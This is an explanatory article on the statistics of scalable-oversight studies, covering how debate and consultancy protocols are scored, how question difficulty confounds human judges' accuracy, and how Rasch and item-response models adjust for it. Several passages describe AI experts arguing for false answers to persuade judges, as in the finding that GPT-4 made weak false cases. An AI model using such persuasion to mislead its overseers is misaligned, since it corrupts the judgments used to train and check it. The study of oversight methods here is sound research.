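# Separating Judge Skill from Question Difficulty in AI Oversight Data

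## How oversight studies score human judges, and why question difficulty confuses the scores

An oversight study measures how well people can judge the work of AI systems that know more than they do. Each participant acts as a judge, deciding whether an AI answer is right, or which of two answers is better, on questions the judge could not answer reliably alone. The researchers give the judges an oversight protocol, which is a procedure for getting help or information before they decide, and check whether it makes their decisions more accurate. They usually measure raw accuracy, the share of a judge's decisions that match the answer key (the answers the researchers treat as correct).

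Raw accuracy depends on both the judge's skill and how hard the judge's questions were. School exams, diagnosis by several doctors and chess rankings have the same problem, and statisticians in those fields developed methods to separate the two decades before people began checking AI answers. Oversight researchers can use those methods, but the methods require data that oversight studies often lack.

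Judges' accuracy matters because developers train AI models partly on human judgments of their answers. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) describes a protocol as a way to produce a training signal for a highly capable AI through a weaker judge. If the judge errs, the training rewards a wrong answer.

### What happens in an oversight study

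Many of these studies are based on a design called sandwiching. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, took it from a 2021 proposal by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra. The experimenter picks a task on which a model does better than a typical person but worse than an expert, then asks non-experts to get reliable work from the model without expert help. In Cotra's version, experts grade the result. Bowman and colleagues replaced the experts with the answer keys of existing multiple-choice tests, and later studies have kept some form of that shortcut.

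Experimenters have used several methods to ensure that judges would struggle to answer the questions on their own. Bowman and colleagues gave judges five minutes to answer a question about a story of some 5,000 words, too little time to read it. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, hid the story from the judges and let only the AI experts quote from it. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, asked freelancers about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language.

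Two protocols are common in oversight studies. In one, called debate, two experts, often copies of the same AI model, argue for opposing answers to a question. The judge reads the exchange, sometimes questioning the debaters, and picks an answer.

In consultancy, a single expert argues for one answer, which is wrong half of the time, while the judge asks questions. The judge then decides without hearing anyone defend the other answer. For this reason, *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi et al., 2023) introduced consultancy as a baseline that debate should outperform.

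In a typical headline result, Khan and colleagues found that human judges were right 88% of the time with debate, 78% with consultancy and 60% with no expert. Each percentage pools many judges and many questions.

### The table of judges and questions

Behind any such percentage lies a table with a row for each judge, a column for each question, and a cell for what that judge decided on that question. Judging is slow, so most of the cells usually stay empty. Here is an invented fragment:

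| | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Q5 | Q6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | right | | wrong | | | |
| Judge 2 | | right | | | wrong | |
| Judge 3 | right | | | | | right |
| Judge 4 | | | wrong | right | | |

Judges 1, 2 and 4 all score 50%. But judge 1 failed on Q3, and so did the only other person who saw it, which suggests that Q3 is hard and that the failure should count for less. Judge 2 failed on Q5, which nobody else saw, so we can't tell from the table whether Q5 is hard or judge 2 is weak.

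Real tables range from full to almost empty. Bowman and colleagues had two groups of five participants, one for each of two tests, and everyone in a group worked on the same 100 questions. Recchia and colleagues gave all 106 of their judges the same 48 questions. Khan and colleagues gave 21 judges 47 questions each, and the judges returned 953 judgments, which nearly fill the table. But a judge who has seen a story under debate cannot judge it afresh under consultancy, so the table for any single protocol is much emptier.

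The data are sparse in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), which had 68 judges and 121 claims about COVID-19, or 8,228 possible cells. Its 448 debate sessions, at about eleven minutes each, were enough to fill roughly 5% of them. The data are even sparser in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), where each of the 507 judges was given a single debate or consultancy so that nothing learned in one session could affect another. This is a sensible precaution, but it leaves every judge with only one entry in their row, like judge 2 on Q5, so we can't tell whether the judge or the question produced the result.

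The kind of entry in the cells matters as much as the number of them, because it decides which statistical models apply.

Researchers with an answer key can mark each decision right or wrong, as in the fragment above. Some studies keep more detail. Recchia and colleagues asked judges for a probability, counted a judge as right if they gave the correct answer more than 50%, and gave half a point for exactly 50%.

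Without an answer key, the cell holds only the label the judge chose, such as "true" or "false", and nobody can mark it. Real oversight usually has no key, since a developer who already had the answers would not need the judges. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) lists the expense of human labels among the weaknesses of current training methods, so the developer cannot easily compensate by collecting more of them. Unmarked labels still carry information, because skilled judges tend to agree with one another. Khan and colleagues relied on this when they cut 30 recruits down to 21. They selected recruits by how much they agreed and how well they explained their decisions, and deliberately did not use the answer key.

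In the remaining case, the judge chooses the better of two responses, with no claim that either is correct. The column then stands for a pair of responses, and the entry records the winner. These entries produce rankings. Khan and colleagues used them to rate their AI debaters, estimating a persuasiveness score for each debater from how often it persuaded the judge.

A single decision can sometimes go into all three kinds of table. When a judge sides with the debater arguing for "yes", that decision provides a label, a mark (once it is checked against the answer key) and a win for that debater. The data therefore don't fully determine which model to use, and researchers analysing the same debates can reasonably start from different tables.

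### How the better judge gets the lower score

Suppose judge A is right on 80% of easy questions and 55% of hard ones, and judge B is right on 90% and 65%. B is better on both, but A gets 80 easy questions and 20 hard ones, while B gets 20 easy and 80 hard.

| | Easy questions | Hard questions | Raw accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 64 of 80 | 11 of 20 | 75% |
| Judge B | 18 of 20 | 52 of 80 | 70% |

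Judge A scores five points higher than Judge B. If both had faced an even mix of easy and hard questions, A would have scored 67.5% and B 77.5%, so the uneven mix turned A's ten-point deficit into a five-point lead. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. More data would not fix the problem. With 10,000 questions each in the same proportions, A would still lead by about five points, and the researchers would be much more confident in the mistaken conclusion that A is the better judge.

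The same problem can affect comparisons between protocols. If A's row is consultancy and B's is debate, the table describes a study in which judges do better with debate on every kind of question, but debate gets a lower overall score because it was used on harder questions. A protocol can also score well because stronger judges happened to use it.

### Putting skill on a scale

Correcting for difficulty requires a scale on which greater skill can offset greater difficulty. Percentages work poorly for this because they cannot exceed 100%. For example, B's ten-point advantage over A cannot hold on questions that A gets right 95% of the time.

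Most of the models therefore use logits. A logit is the natural logarithm of the odds p/(1−p), where p is the probability of a correct judgment. A probability of 80% gives odds of 4 to 1 and a logit of about 1.39. A logit of x converts back to a probability of 1/(1+e^(−x)), and plotting that probability against x gives an S-shaped line, the logistic curve.

| Logit | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
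| Probability of a correct judgment | 12% | 27% | 50% | 73% | 88% | 95% |

The curve is steep in the middle and flat at the ends. One extra logit raises accuracy by 23 percentage points for a judge who is guessing, but by only 7 for a judge who is already right 88% of the time. Logits have no ceiling, so a fixed advantage can apply to both easy and hard questions. The simplest models subtract the question's difficulty from the judge's skill to get the logit.

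This is still an assumption about how judging works. In the example above, B leads A by ten points on both kinds of question, but in logits the lead is 0.81 on the easy ones and 0.42 on the hard ones. A model that gives each judge a single skill number would estimate a lead between those two values.

Skill and difficulty can't be observed directly, so a model estimates both from the pattern of entries, much as a reader of the invented fragment can suspect that Q3 is hard. Fitting the model means finding the skills and difficulties that make the recorded successes and failures most probable. Khan and colleagues calculated their persuasiveness ratings this way, using the Elo scale from chess. The Elo formula is the same logistic curve in different units, with one logit equal to about 174 Elo points.

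*Models*, a textbook chapter from Stanford AIMS Lab on measuring the abilities of AI systems, explains which comparisons such numbers support. An accuracy of 86% gives the share of correct answers, but without a fitted model it supports only a ranking by ability. With a fitted model that expresses skill in logits, the differences between skills are also meaningful. Ratios are not, because the zero point is a convention, so a judge at 2 logits is not twice as skilled as a judge at 1. The chapter's examples are AI models, but the same reasoning applies to human judges.

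Recchia and colleagues fitted a model with a term for each judge and a term for each question, and found that questions varied far more than judges, with a standard deviation of 0.85 logits against 0.29. If an average judge puts 73% on the correct answer to an average question, a judge one standard deviation better would put 78% on it, and the average judge would put 86% on the correct answer to a question one standard deviation easier. These logits describe stated confidence in the correct answer, which is not quite the same as the chance of being right. All the judges had also completed a small version of the task beforehand, which may have made them more alike than new recruits would be. Still, if other studies resemble this one, a judge's score on a handful of questions depends mostly on which questions the judge was given.

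Analyses often leave out question difficulty. Rahman and colleagues also used a model in logits, with a term for each judge but none for each claim. This does little harm to a comparison of protocols as long as the protocols got similar claims, but a judge who got a hard batch will look like a poor judge.

### Who wants to know a judge's skill

When two protocols produce different scores, the difference may come from the judges, whose skill can vary widely. Bowman and colleagues dropped one of the five participants in each of their two tasks. On exam questions, the dropped participant scored 84% without the model, while the others scored 57%. On reading comprehension, the corresponding scores were 89% and 49%. All five people on a task answered the same questions, so question difficulty cannot explain these gaps. In a small group, one such person could shift the scores enough to be mistaken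 for the effect of a protocol.

Carro and colleagues partly avoid the problem by asking each judge for an answer before and after the session. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% with consultancy. The two groups differed by ten points before any expert had argued, a gap that chance can easily produce with about a hundred judges per condition. Debate leads by 9 points when only the final scores are compared, and by 19 when the changes are compared.

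Other researchers want to choose or train judges. Recchia and colleagues say they partly wanted to learn from the most successful judges and so improve the feedback that AI models train on. That requires distinguishing skilled judges from those who happened to get easier questions.

A skill estimate would also help anyone who combines several judges' labels into one verdict give the better judges more weight. Carro and colleagues had only one decision per judge, and so no track record, so they weighted the votes by self-reported confidence. After debate, the weighted vote reached 65.3% and the plain majority vote 62.5%, but the weighted vote had also started about three points higher, so both gained the same 19 points from the debate. Their data cannot show whether weights based on skill would do better.

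There are four main ways to deal with the confounding. One is to distribute the questions evenly among judges and count correct answers, since a balanced design removes the problem without a model. Item-response models, which come from exam scoring, use right-or-wrong entries to estimate each judge's skill and each question's difficulty on one scale. Annotator models are for labels without a key, and use the pattern of agreement to estimate the true answers and each judge's habitual errors together. Paired-comparison models with a term for each judge use choices between two responses to estimate how good each response is, while allowing for some judges choosing more reliably than others.

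## The case for raw accuracy and a balanced design

Judge A overtook judge B only because A got mostly easy questions and B mostly hard ones. Researchers can prevent this by giving every judge the same questions, or by assigning questions at random so that no judge gets an easier set on average.

Random assignment works without any theory of how skill and difficulty combine. Each judge has some chance of being right on each question under each protocol, and the researchers don't need to know those chances. If they match judges, questions and protocols at random, the expected accuracy under debate is the average of all the debate chances, and likewise for consultancy. The difference between the two observed accuracies therefore estimates the average benefit of debate over consultancy. This holds even if a judge is good at law and bad at medicine, which a model with one skill number per judge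 rules out.

Differences in difficulty average out better over more questions. Suppose judges are right 85% of the time on half of the questions and 60% of the time on the other half. Over 400 randomly drawn sessions, the share of hard questions typically differs from one half by 2.5 percentage points, which shifts accuracy by about 0.6 of a point. Over nine questions, roughly the number each debate judge answered in the study by Rahman and colleagues, the share typically differs by 17 points, which shifts accuracy by about 4. Randomisation therefore protects comparisons of protocols far better than rankings of judges. Even for a single judge, though, difficulty matters less than ordinary luck, which moves a score on nine answers by about 15 points.

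Most oversight researchers want to compare protocols. A developer choosing between debate and consultancy needs to know how often the resulting training signal will be wrong. Raw accuracy gives this directly as a percentage, while a difference in logits means little to the developer until someone converts it back into one.

### Debate against consultancy in 2023

Michael and colleagues collected their data at New York University between February and August 2023. Their 19 participants were twelve undergraduates from the university's debate team, six members of the research team and a master's student. The same people served as debaters and judges. The questions were about science fiction stories that the judge could not read, but the experts could show the judge short verbatim quotes. The judge gave a probability for each of two answers after every round and chose when to stop, with a small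 penalty for each extra round. In some sessions, GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, replaced the human experts.

Over 413 sessions, judges were right in 84% of human debates and 74% of human consultancies (p = 0.04). The debates were 68% as long as the consultancies, so the judges did not do better simply by reading more. With GPT-4 as the expert, accuracy was 78% in debate and 80% in consultancy, with no significant difference. Judges of the GPT-4 consultant were right 87% of the time when it argued for the wrong answer and 74% when it argued for the right one, because it was bad at making a false case. Current models can't be counted on to share that weakness, so the 78% and 80% figures are now mostly of historical interest.

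Readers can check the main result against the published breakdown of mistakes, which is consistent with 24 wrong decisions in 154 human debates and 25 in 96 human consultancies, or error rates of 15.6% and 26.0%. The gap is about twice its standard error of 5.2 points, which gives p = 0.04. If judges had decided one more debate wrongly, p would have been about 0.06, above the usual 0.05 threshold.

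Michael and colleagues also reported that judges varied in skill. The top two were right in all 36 human debates they judged between them, and everyone in the top half scored at least 90%. These are raw scores, and luck could explain much of them. If the top two judged 18 debates each, a judge with an 84% chance of being right would have a perfect record about one time in 23. The top two were also picked from a pool of up to 19 judges, which makes a lucky perfect record more likely.

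### A skill term for each judge

The p-value of 0.04 assumes that every session is an independent draw from the same pool of judges and questions. Michael and colleagues pointed out that this was not strictly true. They added consultancy only in June and the AI debaters in July, while some participants left, others joined, and some worked much faster than others. The mix of judges therefore differed slightly between the debates and the consultancies.

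To allow for this, they fitted a mixed-effects logistic model in an appendix. In slightly simplified notation, the chance p that judge j is right in setting s is

logit(p) = β₀ + β(s) + u(j) + v(s, j)

Here β₀ is the logit for an average judge in human debate, and β(s) is the shift for an average judge in one of the other settings. These are fixed effects, meaning single numbers to estimate. The random effects are u(j), judge j's general skill, and v(s, j), how much better or worse that judge does in setting s in particular. The model treats the judges as a sample from a wider population with a bell-shaped spread of skill, and estimates how wide the spread is. This pulls the skill estimate for a judge with a perfect record toward the group average.

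The estimates were β₀ = 1.8 and a variance of 0.2 for general skill. The last column below shows the results as percentages for judges one standard deviation below average, at average, and one standard deviation above.

| Setting | Sessions | Raw accuracy | Shift β(s) | p-value of shift | Extra judge variance | Weaker / average / stronger judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 154 | 84% | 0 (reference) | – | 0 (reference) | 80% / 86% / 90% |
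| Human consultancy | 96 | 74% | −0.7 | 0.0487 | 0.3 | 60% / 75% / 86% |
| AI debate | 87 | 78% | −0.5 | 0.2646 | 0.6 | 60% / 79% / 90% |
| AI consultancy | 76 | 80% | 0.0 | 0.9435 | 2.8 | 52% / 86% / 97% |

The shift of −0.7 means consultancy halves an average judge's odds of being right. Its p-value is only slightly higher than the 0.04 from the plain comparison, so the finding still held, though barely, after adjusting for which judges answered which questions. This gives some support for using raw accuracy.

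Judges differ little in human debate, where a weaker one is right 80% of the time and a stronger one 90%, but a lot in AI consultancy, where the weaker judge is close to guessing and the stronger one is almost always right. This wider spread also explains why the table shows lower raw accuracy for AI consultancy, even though the average judge does as well there as in human debate. The average judge is right 86% of the time, and accuracy can fall much further below that than it can rise above it. But estimating the spread among judges requires many sessions per judge, and 76 sessions split equally among all 19 participants would be only four each, so the figure of 2.8 may be far off.

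### The missing difficulty term

Nothing in the equation stands for the question, so a hard batch counts against the judge who got it.

Michael and colleagues defended this by comparing variances. If some questions were much harder than others, debates on the same question would tend to end the same way. Correctness (1 for right, 0 for wrong) would then vary less within a question than across the whole data set. They found no such pattern. In human debates the variance was 0.13 overall and 0.15 within questions, and in human consultancies it was 0.20 and 0.21. Grouping the sessions by story gave similar results. They concluded that they had no clear evidence that the story or question strongly determined the outcome.

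The wording is fair, but the check is weak. It covered 155 human debates at an average of 1.45 per question, or about 107 questions, so at most 48 of them can have had a second debate. The check was impossible for AI consultancy, which had only one session per question. Two debates on one question have a variance of 0 if they end the same way and 0.5 if they don't, and an average over 48 such pairs has a standard error of about 0.03. If these questions differed as much as those of Recchia and colleagues, with a standard deviation of 0.85 logits, the variance within questions would be about 0.12 instead of 0.13, a difference too small for the check to detect.

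The estimates also look noisy. The average variance within groups can't exceed the total variance, but six of the seven grouped estimates did.

The choice of questions is a better argument for leaving difficulty out. Michael and colleagues used only questions that most readers got wrong after 45 seconds with the story and that all readers got right with unlimited time. They also required that the answer depend on more than a sentence or two of the story. These rules should have removed the easiest questions and many of the ambiguous ones. Some bad questions remained, and Michael and colleagues traced 13% of the mistaken debates to a question with a false premise or a plainly wrong answer in the key.

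Both protocols drew on the same kind of question in any case, so the omission probably does little harm to the comparison between them.

### How later studies handle judges and questions

Researchers running human studies in 2025 and 2026 mostly kept accuracy as their main measure, but they handled judges and questions quite differently.

In their Study 1, Recchia and colleagues gave 192 people four questions each from a pool of 192. To balance what they knew about difficulty beforehand, they gave everyone one question from each of four subjects, and exactly three that the AI model had answered correctly when asked directly. They planned to analyse the results using statistical models with a random effect for each participant and each question. Some of these models failed to converge, meaning the software found no stable best estimate. Others gave singular fits, where a variance is typically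 estimated as zero because the data are too sparse to estimate it well. This is not surprising with about four answers per person and four per question. Recchia and colleagues therefore also reported simpler models without those effects. Wherever they could fit both versions, the two agreed on whether the data supported the hypothesis.

Study 2 used a balanced design, in which 106 judges all answered the same 48 questions. This was expensive, at $17.50 per answer, and each answer took about 20 minutes of online research, or about 16 hours per judge. Every judge saw an AI model's answer, and half also got AI-written guidelines on what to look up. The main analysis was a t-test on the judges' scores, which requires no assumption about the questions. Judges with guidelines averaged 73% and those without averaged 74% (p = 0.19).

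A balanced design also lets anyone compare the judges directly. The standard deviations of scores within the two groups were 6 and 4 points. Over 48 questions, luck alone would produce a standard deviation of about 5 or 6 points among equally skilled judges. So the raw scores are almost no evidence that one of these judges was better than another. Scores varied more among ten people who worked without any AI help. Two scored 90% and 88%, above all 106 participants in the main study, and two others scored 50% and 58%.

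Recchia and colleagues backed up the t-tests with a mixed-effects model that had terms for participants and questions. The two analyses gave different results on one measure, the rise in people's confidence in the correct answer between the start and the end, in logits. The guidelines reduced this rise by 0.17 in the t-test (p = 0.09) and by 0.16 in the model (p = 0.010). The estimates are nearly the same, but only the model's is statistically significant. This is probably because the model allowed people to differ in their overall level but not in how much they improved, so it counted one person's 48 improvements as 48 separate pieces of evidence. The t-test counts each person once, so it is safer to rely on here.

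*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) tested nine ways of helping people fact-check sentences written by an AI model. The researchers split raters into ten groups, one of them unaided, and gave every group sentences from the same set of 611. Each group had about 72 people, who rated about 36 sentences each. The researchers counted only each person's first 42 ratings so that fast workers would not dominate the results. On the 280 sentences where the AI was least sure, raters were right 69.3% of the time unaided and 73.3% with search results and quoted evidence (p = 0.023).

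Separate groups can differ in skill by chance, but with groups this large the difference should be modest. If raters' true accuracy had a standard deviation of 10 points, the averages of two groups of 72 would typically differ by 1.7 points. To compare the raters' majority votes with the AI's own verdicts, the researchers used a regression with a random effect for the conversation each sentence came from. This adjusts for differences between questions, whereas Michael and colleagues had adjusted for differences between judges.

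Rahman and colleagues' results are a useful warning about comparing subgroups by raw accuracy. By that measure, debate beat consultancy by 15.2 points among judges with mainstream views on COVID-19 and by 4.7 points among sceptics. But when they tested whether the benefit differed between the two groups, using a mixed-effects model with judge terms, the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.13).

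Carro and colleagues could not have used judge terms, because each person judged only once. They balanced assignment over ten topics, drew the specific claim within each topic at random, and for the main comparison used McNemar's test on answers before and after the session. This test uses only the people who changed their minds, comparing how many moved from wrong to right with how many moved from right to wrong. Because it compares each person's two answers on the same claim, skill and difficulty cancel out. For a debate condition in which the claim changed between the two answers, they calculated an uncertainty range that allows for similarity between claims on the same topic. The range was 49% to 67%, about the same as without that adjustment, though ten topics are too few for much confidence in either range.

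### Where raw accuracy misleads

Raw accuracy can mislead even when the design is perfect. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) argues that it is the wrong measure for comparing protocols. A judge who believes whatever the AI chooses to say would be very accurate, because current models mostly choose the correct answer, but would provide no oversight. The paper proposes measuring how much a protocol rewards honesty. Its score is the logarithm of the probability the judge gives the true answer when an AI argues for it, minus the logarithm of the probability the judge gives the false answer when an AI argues for that. The score is about 0.29 for a judge who believes an honest AI with probability 0.8 and a lying one with probability 0.6, and zero for a judge who believes everything.

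In Study 2 of Recchia and colleagues, the AI's answers were right 75% of the time, so a participant who always agreed with the AI would have beaten the average of both groups. Estimating the judges' skill more carefully would not solve this practical problem.

Other failures come from the study design. In a pooled percentage, judges who do more sessions count for more. The two perfect judges in the New York study account for 36 of its 154 human debates, and without them, accuracy in human debate falls from 84% to about 80%. Dropping the best judges from only one side of a comparison would be unfair, but the change shows how much the result depends on who judged. Rahman and colleagues collected 448 sessions under each protocol, with an average of 6.6 consultancies and 8.8 debates per participant. If those averages count only the people who took part, about 68 people judged consultancies and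 only 51 judged debates. Accuracy before the sessions was similar, at 61.4% and 63.2%, so the difference in judges probably had little effect, but random assignment would have made this check unnecessary.

Judges also change over time. Recchia and colleagues recruited in two waves, and for the second they added a bonus for correct answers and revised the instructions. In the first wave, participants scored 72% with guidelines and 74% without them (p = 0.027). In the second, they scored 75% with guidelines and 74% without. If the study had tested only people without guidelines in the first wave and only people with them in the second, the guidelines would have appeared to help slightly. *Human-AI Complementarity* reran its unaided condition because raters might have improved with practice or might work differently at another time of the week.

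Comparisons across studies are the weakest of all. With debate, judges were right 84% of the time for Michael and colleagues, 70% for Rahman and colleagues and 58% for Carro and colleagues. But judges in the first study began with almost no idea of the answer, while Rahman's began at 63% accuracy and Carro's at 41%. Accuracy therefore rose by 16 points for Carro and colleagues and by only 7 for Rahman and colleagues, even though Rahman's judges had the higher final score. The studies used different judges, questions and AI models, and the percentages can't show which of these caused the gaps. A statistical model couldn't separate them either, unless the studies shared some questions or judges.

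## The case for item-response models: one scale for judges and questions

Even with random assignment, a judge's score depends on the handful of questions they were given. Exam boards have the same problem when pupils sit different versions of a test, and they correct for it with item-response models. These models calculate the probability that a person answers a question, or "item", correctly from the person's skill and the item's properties.

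The simplest of these models grew out of a study of reading. In 1951 the Danish Ministry of Social Affairs wanted to know how 125 former pupils with serious reading difficulties had progressed at school. The pupils had read harder texts as they improved, so their error counts weren't directly comparable. Georg Rasch, the project's statistician, measured how much harder one text was than another by having about 500 other schoolchildren each read two or three of them, as he recalled in *On Specific Objectivity* (Rasch, 1977). His 1960 book, *Probabilistic Models for Some Intelligence and Attainment Tests*, included a version of this method for answers that are either right or wrong, which statisticians now call the Rasch model.

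### Skill minus difficulty

Rasch gave each person a number for ability and each question a number for easiness, and multiplied the two to get the odds of a right answer. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. If b stands for difficulty, the opposite of easiness on the logarithmic scale, the sum becomes a difference:

logit(p) = θ − b

Here p is the probability that a judge with skill θ is right on a question of difficulty b. A judge with a skill of 1 has a logit of 2 on a question of difficulty −1, and so is right 88% of the time. On a question of difficulty 1, the same judge has a logit of 0 and is right half the time. A question's difficulty is therefore the skill at which a judge is right half the time.

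The model also assumes that, once the skills and difficulties are fixed, all answers are independent of one another. *An Individualistic Approach to Item Analysis*, an article Rasch published in 1966, states this explicitly. The assumption fails if, for example, several judges fall for the same bad argument.

To compare protocols, researchers add a term β for each protocol to judge skill θ and question difficulty b, giving logit(p) = θ + β − b. Michael and colleagues used nearly the same equation but left out b. When judges give ratings, the many-facet Rasch model adds a term for how harsh or lenient each judge is.

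### Estimating both at once

When the skills and difficulties in the Rasch model take the values that make the recorded answers most probable, each judge's probabilities of being right on the questions they answered add up to the number they got right. Each question's probabilities, added over the judges who answered it, likewise equal the number of judges who got it right.

A computer can find such values by repeated estimation. Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo (2018), in *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks*, describe a procedure from a 1968 work by the statistician Allan Birnbaum. It starts with rough estimates of skill, such as the number of right answers, and treats these as correct to estimate the properties of the questions. It then uses the question estimates to re-estimate the skills, and repeats both steps until the estimates barely change. If both weak and strong judges get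 a question wrong, its estimated difficulty rises, which raises the estimated skill of the judges who had to answer it.

The procedure fails when a judge or question has only right answers or only wrong ones. The two New York judges with perfect records would get infinite skill, because raising θ always makes an unbroken run of right answers more probable. In the invented table in the first section, everyone who saw Q1 was right, everyone who saw Q3 was wrong, and the other columns are just as uniform, so all six difficulties come out infinite. Shrinking the estimates toward the group average makes them finite, but with so few answers they mostly reflect that average.

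The researcher must also choose a zero point. Adding 5 to every skill and every difficulty changes none of the differences between them, and so none of the probabilities, which means the data can't determine the zero point. Rasch (1961), in *On General Laws and the Meaning of Measurement in Psychology*, chose one question as a reference and set its difficulty to zero. Researchers also commonly set the average difficulty or the average skill to zero. A skill of 0.6 means little unless the researcher states which zero point was used.

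### The raw score is enough when everyone answers the same questions

Suppose the difficulties are known and we want one judge's skill. Because the answers are independent, the probability of the judge's whole row is the product of the probabilities of the single answers. Its logarithm is

θ × (number right) − (sum of the difficulties of the questions answered right) − Σ log(1 + e^(θ−b))

The last sum runs over every question the judge answered, right or wrong, and the middle term doesn't contain θ. So the judge's answers affect the estimate of θ only through the number right. Statisticians call this number a sufficient statistic because, once we know it, the remaining detail in the answers adds no information about skill.

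Under the Rasch model, two judges who each get 30 of the same 48 questions right receive the same skill estimate, even if one of them got mostly hard questions right and missed several easy ones. Getting a hard question right is stronger evidence of high skill, but missing an easy one is stronger evidence of low skill, and the two effects cancel exactly. If many judges miss easy questions while getting hard ones right, the researcher should doubt the model.

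In a balanced study, the Rasch model ranks the judges exactly as raw accuracy does and changes only the spacing between them. On 48 equally hard questions, going from 24 right to 25 raises a judge's skill estimate by 0.08 logits, while going from 40 to 41 raises it by 0.16. Recchia and colleagues' Study 2 was balanced, so they would have gained nothing from the model if they had only wanted to rank the judges.

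Stanford AIMS Lab also proves the converse: if the chance of a right answer depends only on the difference between skill and difficulty, and the raw score is sufficient, then the curve must be logistic. The chapter concludes that reporting an average score is justified only if the raw score is sufficient, and therefore only if the Rasch model fits. This conclusion applies to anyone who reads the average as a measure of the judges' underlying skill, but it is too strong for researchers who report the average only as the share of correct decisions.

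### Comparing judges who saw different questions

The model is more useful when judges answer different questions. On any given question, the stronger judge's odds of being right equal the weaker judge's odds multiplied by e raised to the difference between their skills. The multiplier doesn't depend on the question's difficulty, so a judge who is one logit better has 2.7 times the odds of being right on every question.

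This gives a way to compare two judges without estimating any difficulty. The comparison uses only the questions that both judges answered and exactly one got right. If the first judge was right on 15 of these and the second on 5, the ratio is 3 to 1, and the estimated difference in skill is the logarithm of 3, or 1.10 logits. McNemar's test, which Carro and colleagues use, relies on the same cancellation of difficulty.

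Rasch said he had not grasped the importance of this property until 1959, when he showed a model of reading speed to the Norwegian economist Ragnar Frisch. Frisch listened politely until the number describing the reader dropped out of an equation, then kept returning to its disappearance for the rest of the conversation. Two years later Rasch made it a requirement that a comparison between two people not depend on which questions the researcher used or who else took part. He called this specific objectivity. In a 1977 essay, he mocked the alternative by imagining that the heights of books on a shelf could affect a comparison between the volumes of a glass and a bottle.

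In an oversight study, this would let researchers give each judge whatever questions were convenient and still put all the judges on one scale, provided enough questions overlap. But the property holds for real judges only to the extent that the model fits. *Specific objectivity*, a short note on Rasch's term, describes such independence as a consequence of data fitting the model. This independence fails, for example, if one judge knows law and another knows surgery.

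Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo, who apply item-response models to AI systems, warn that their estimates depend on the set of systems and problems, and may change when the set does. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, say that item-response parameters depend strongly on both. This dependence is a real failure if it changes the differences between judges' skill estimates, but some of it is harmless. For example, if zero is the average skill, adding strong judges lowers the other judges' estimates without changing the differences between them.

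Researchers can check for that failure. Rasch grouped children by their total number of reading errors and found that the relative difficulty of the texts was the same for weak and strong readers. A researcher could do the same with judges by estimating question difficulty separately from the lower-scoring and higher-scoring halves. The check can be more direct when the judges are AI models. As Stanford AIMS Lab points out, a model can answer the same question many times with no memory of its earlier answers, so researchers can observe its chance of being right on that question. With human judges, they have to infer that chance from a single answer.

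### Two judges with unequal questions

The reversal in the first section, where the better judge got the lower score, also happens with a more realistic number of questions. Suppose each judge answers 20 questions, and that easy questions have a difficulty of −1 and hard ones a difficulty of 1.

| | Easy questions | Hard questions | Number right | Raw accuracy | Estimated skill | Standard error |
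|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 16 | 4 | 15 | 75% | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| Judge B | 4 | 16 | 12 | 60% | 1.11 | 0.48 |

Judge A's skill is the value of θ at which the expected number of right answers is 15. That value is 0.63, where the chance of being right is 84% on an easy question and 41% on a hard one. Sixteen easy questions then give 13.4 expected right answers and four hard ones give 1.6, for a total of 15. For judge B, the value is 1.11, where the chances are 89% and 53% and the expected total is 12. We don't need to know which questions each judge got right, because the number right is sufficient once we know which questions the judge answered.

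Judge B now leads by 0.48 logits. On an even mix of easy and hard questions, the model predicts that B would be right 71% of the time and A 62%.

Twenty questions per judge are too few to establish the reversal. Each question adds p(1−p) to the statistical information about θ, and the standard error is one divided by the square root of the total. A question adds the most when the judge has an even chance of getting it right, so B's mostly hard questions measure B slightly better than A's mostly easy ones measure A. The difference of 0.48 has a standard error of about 0.74. Two equally skilled judges would differ by 0.48 or more about half of the time. At the same success rates, establishing the reversal would take roughly 180 questions per judge. A's 15-point lead in raw accuracy isn't established either, since its standard error is also about 15 points.

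These standard errors also treat the question difficulties as known. A real study has to estimate them, and the ranking of A and B depends on the estimates. Suppose a judge is right on 80% of easy questions and 55% of hard ones, a gap of 1.19 logits instead of 2. That judge would be expected to get 15 of A's questions right and 12 of B's, so the two scores could come from equally skilled judges. With any smaller gap, A ranks above B. The questions used by Recchia and colleagues varied enough in difficulty that gaps on either side of 1.19 would be quite ordinary.

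### Questions that separate judges sharply or barely

The Rasch model assumes that every question is equally good at telling strong judges from weak ones. This is unlikely to be true of a real set of questions. If one sentence in a story settles the answer, careful judges will find it and careless ones will not. If the question is vague, every judge's result may be mostly luck.

Birnbaum's two-parameter model, published in 1968, gives each question its own discrimination, a:

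logit(p) = a(θ − b)

The table shows the chance of a right answer on four questions that all have a difficulty of 0.

| Skill | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination 0.5 | 27% | 38% | 50% | 62% | 73% |
| Discrimination 1 (Rasch) | 12% | 27% | 50% | 73% | 88% |
| Discrimination 2 | 2% | 12% | 50% | 88% | 98% |
| Discrimination −1 | 88% | 73% | 50% | 27% | 12% |

The researcher now has to fix the unit of the scale as well as its zero, because doubling all the skills and difficulties and halving the discriminations leaves the predicted probabilities unchanged. A common choice is to give the skills a standard deviation of 1.

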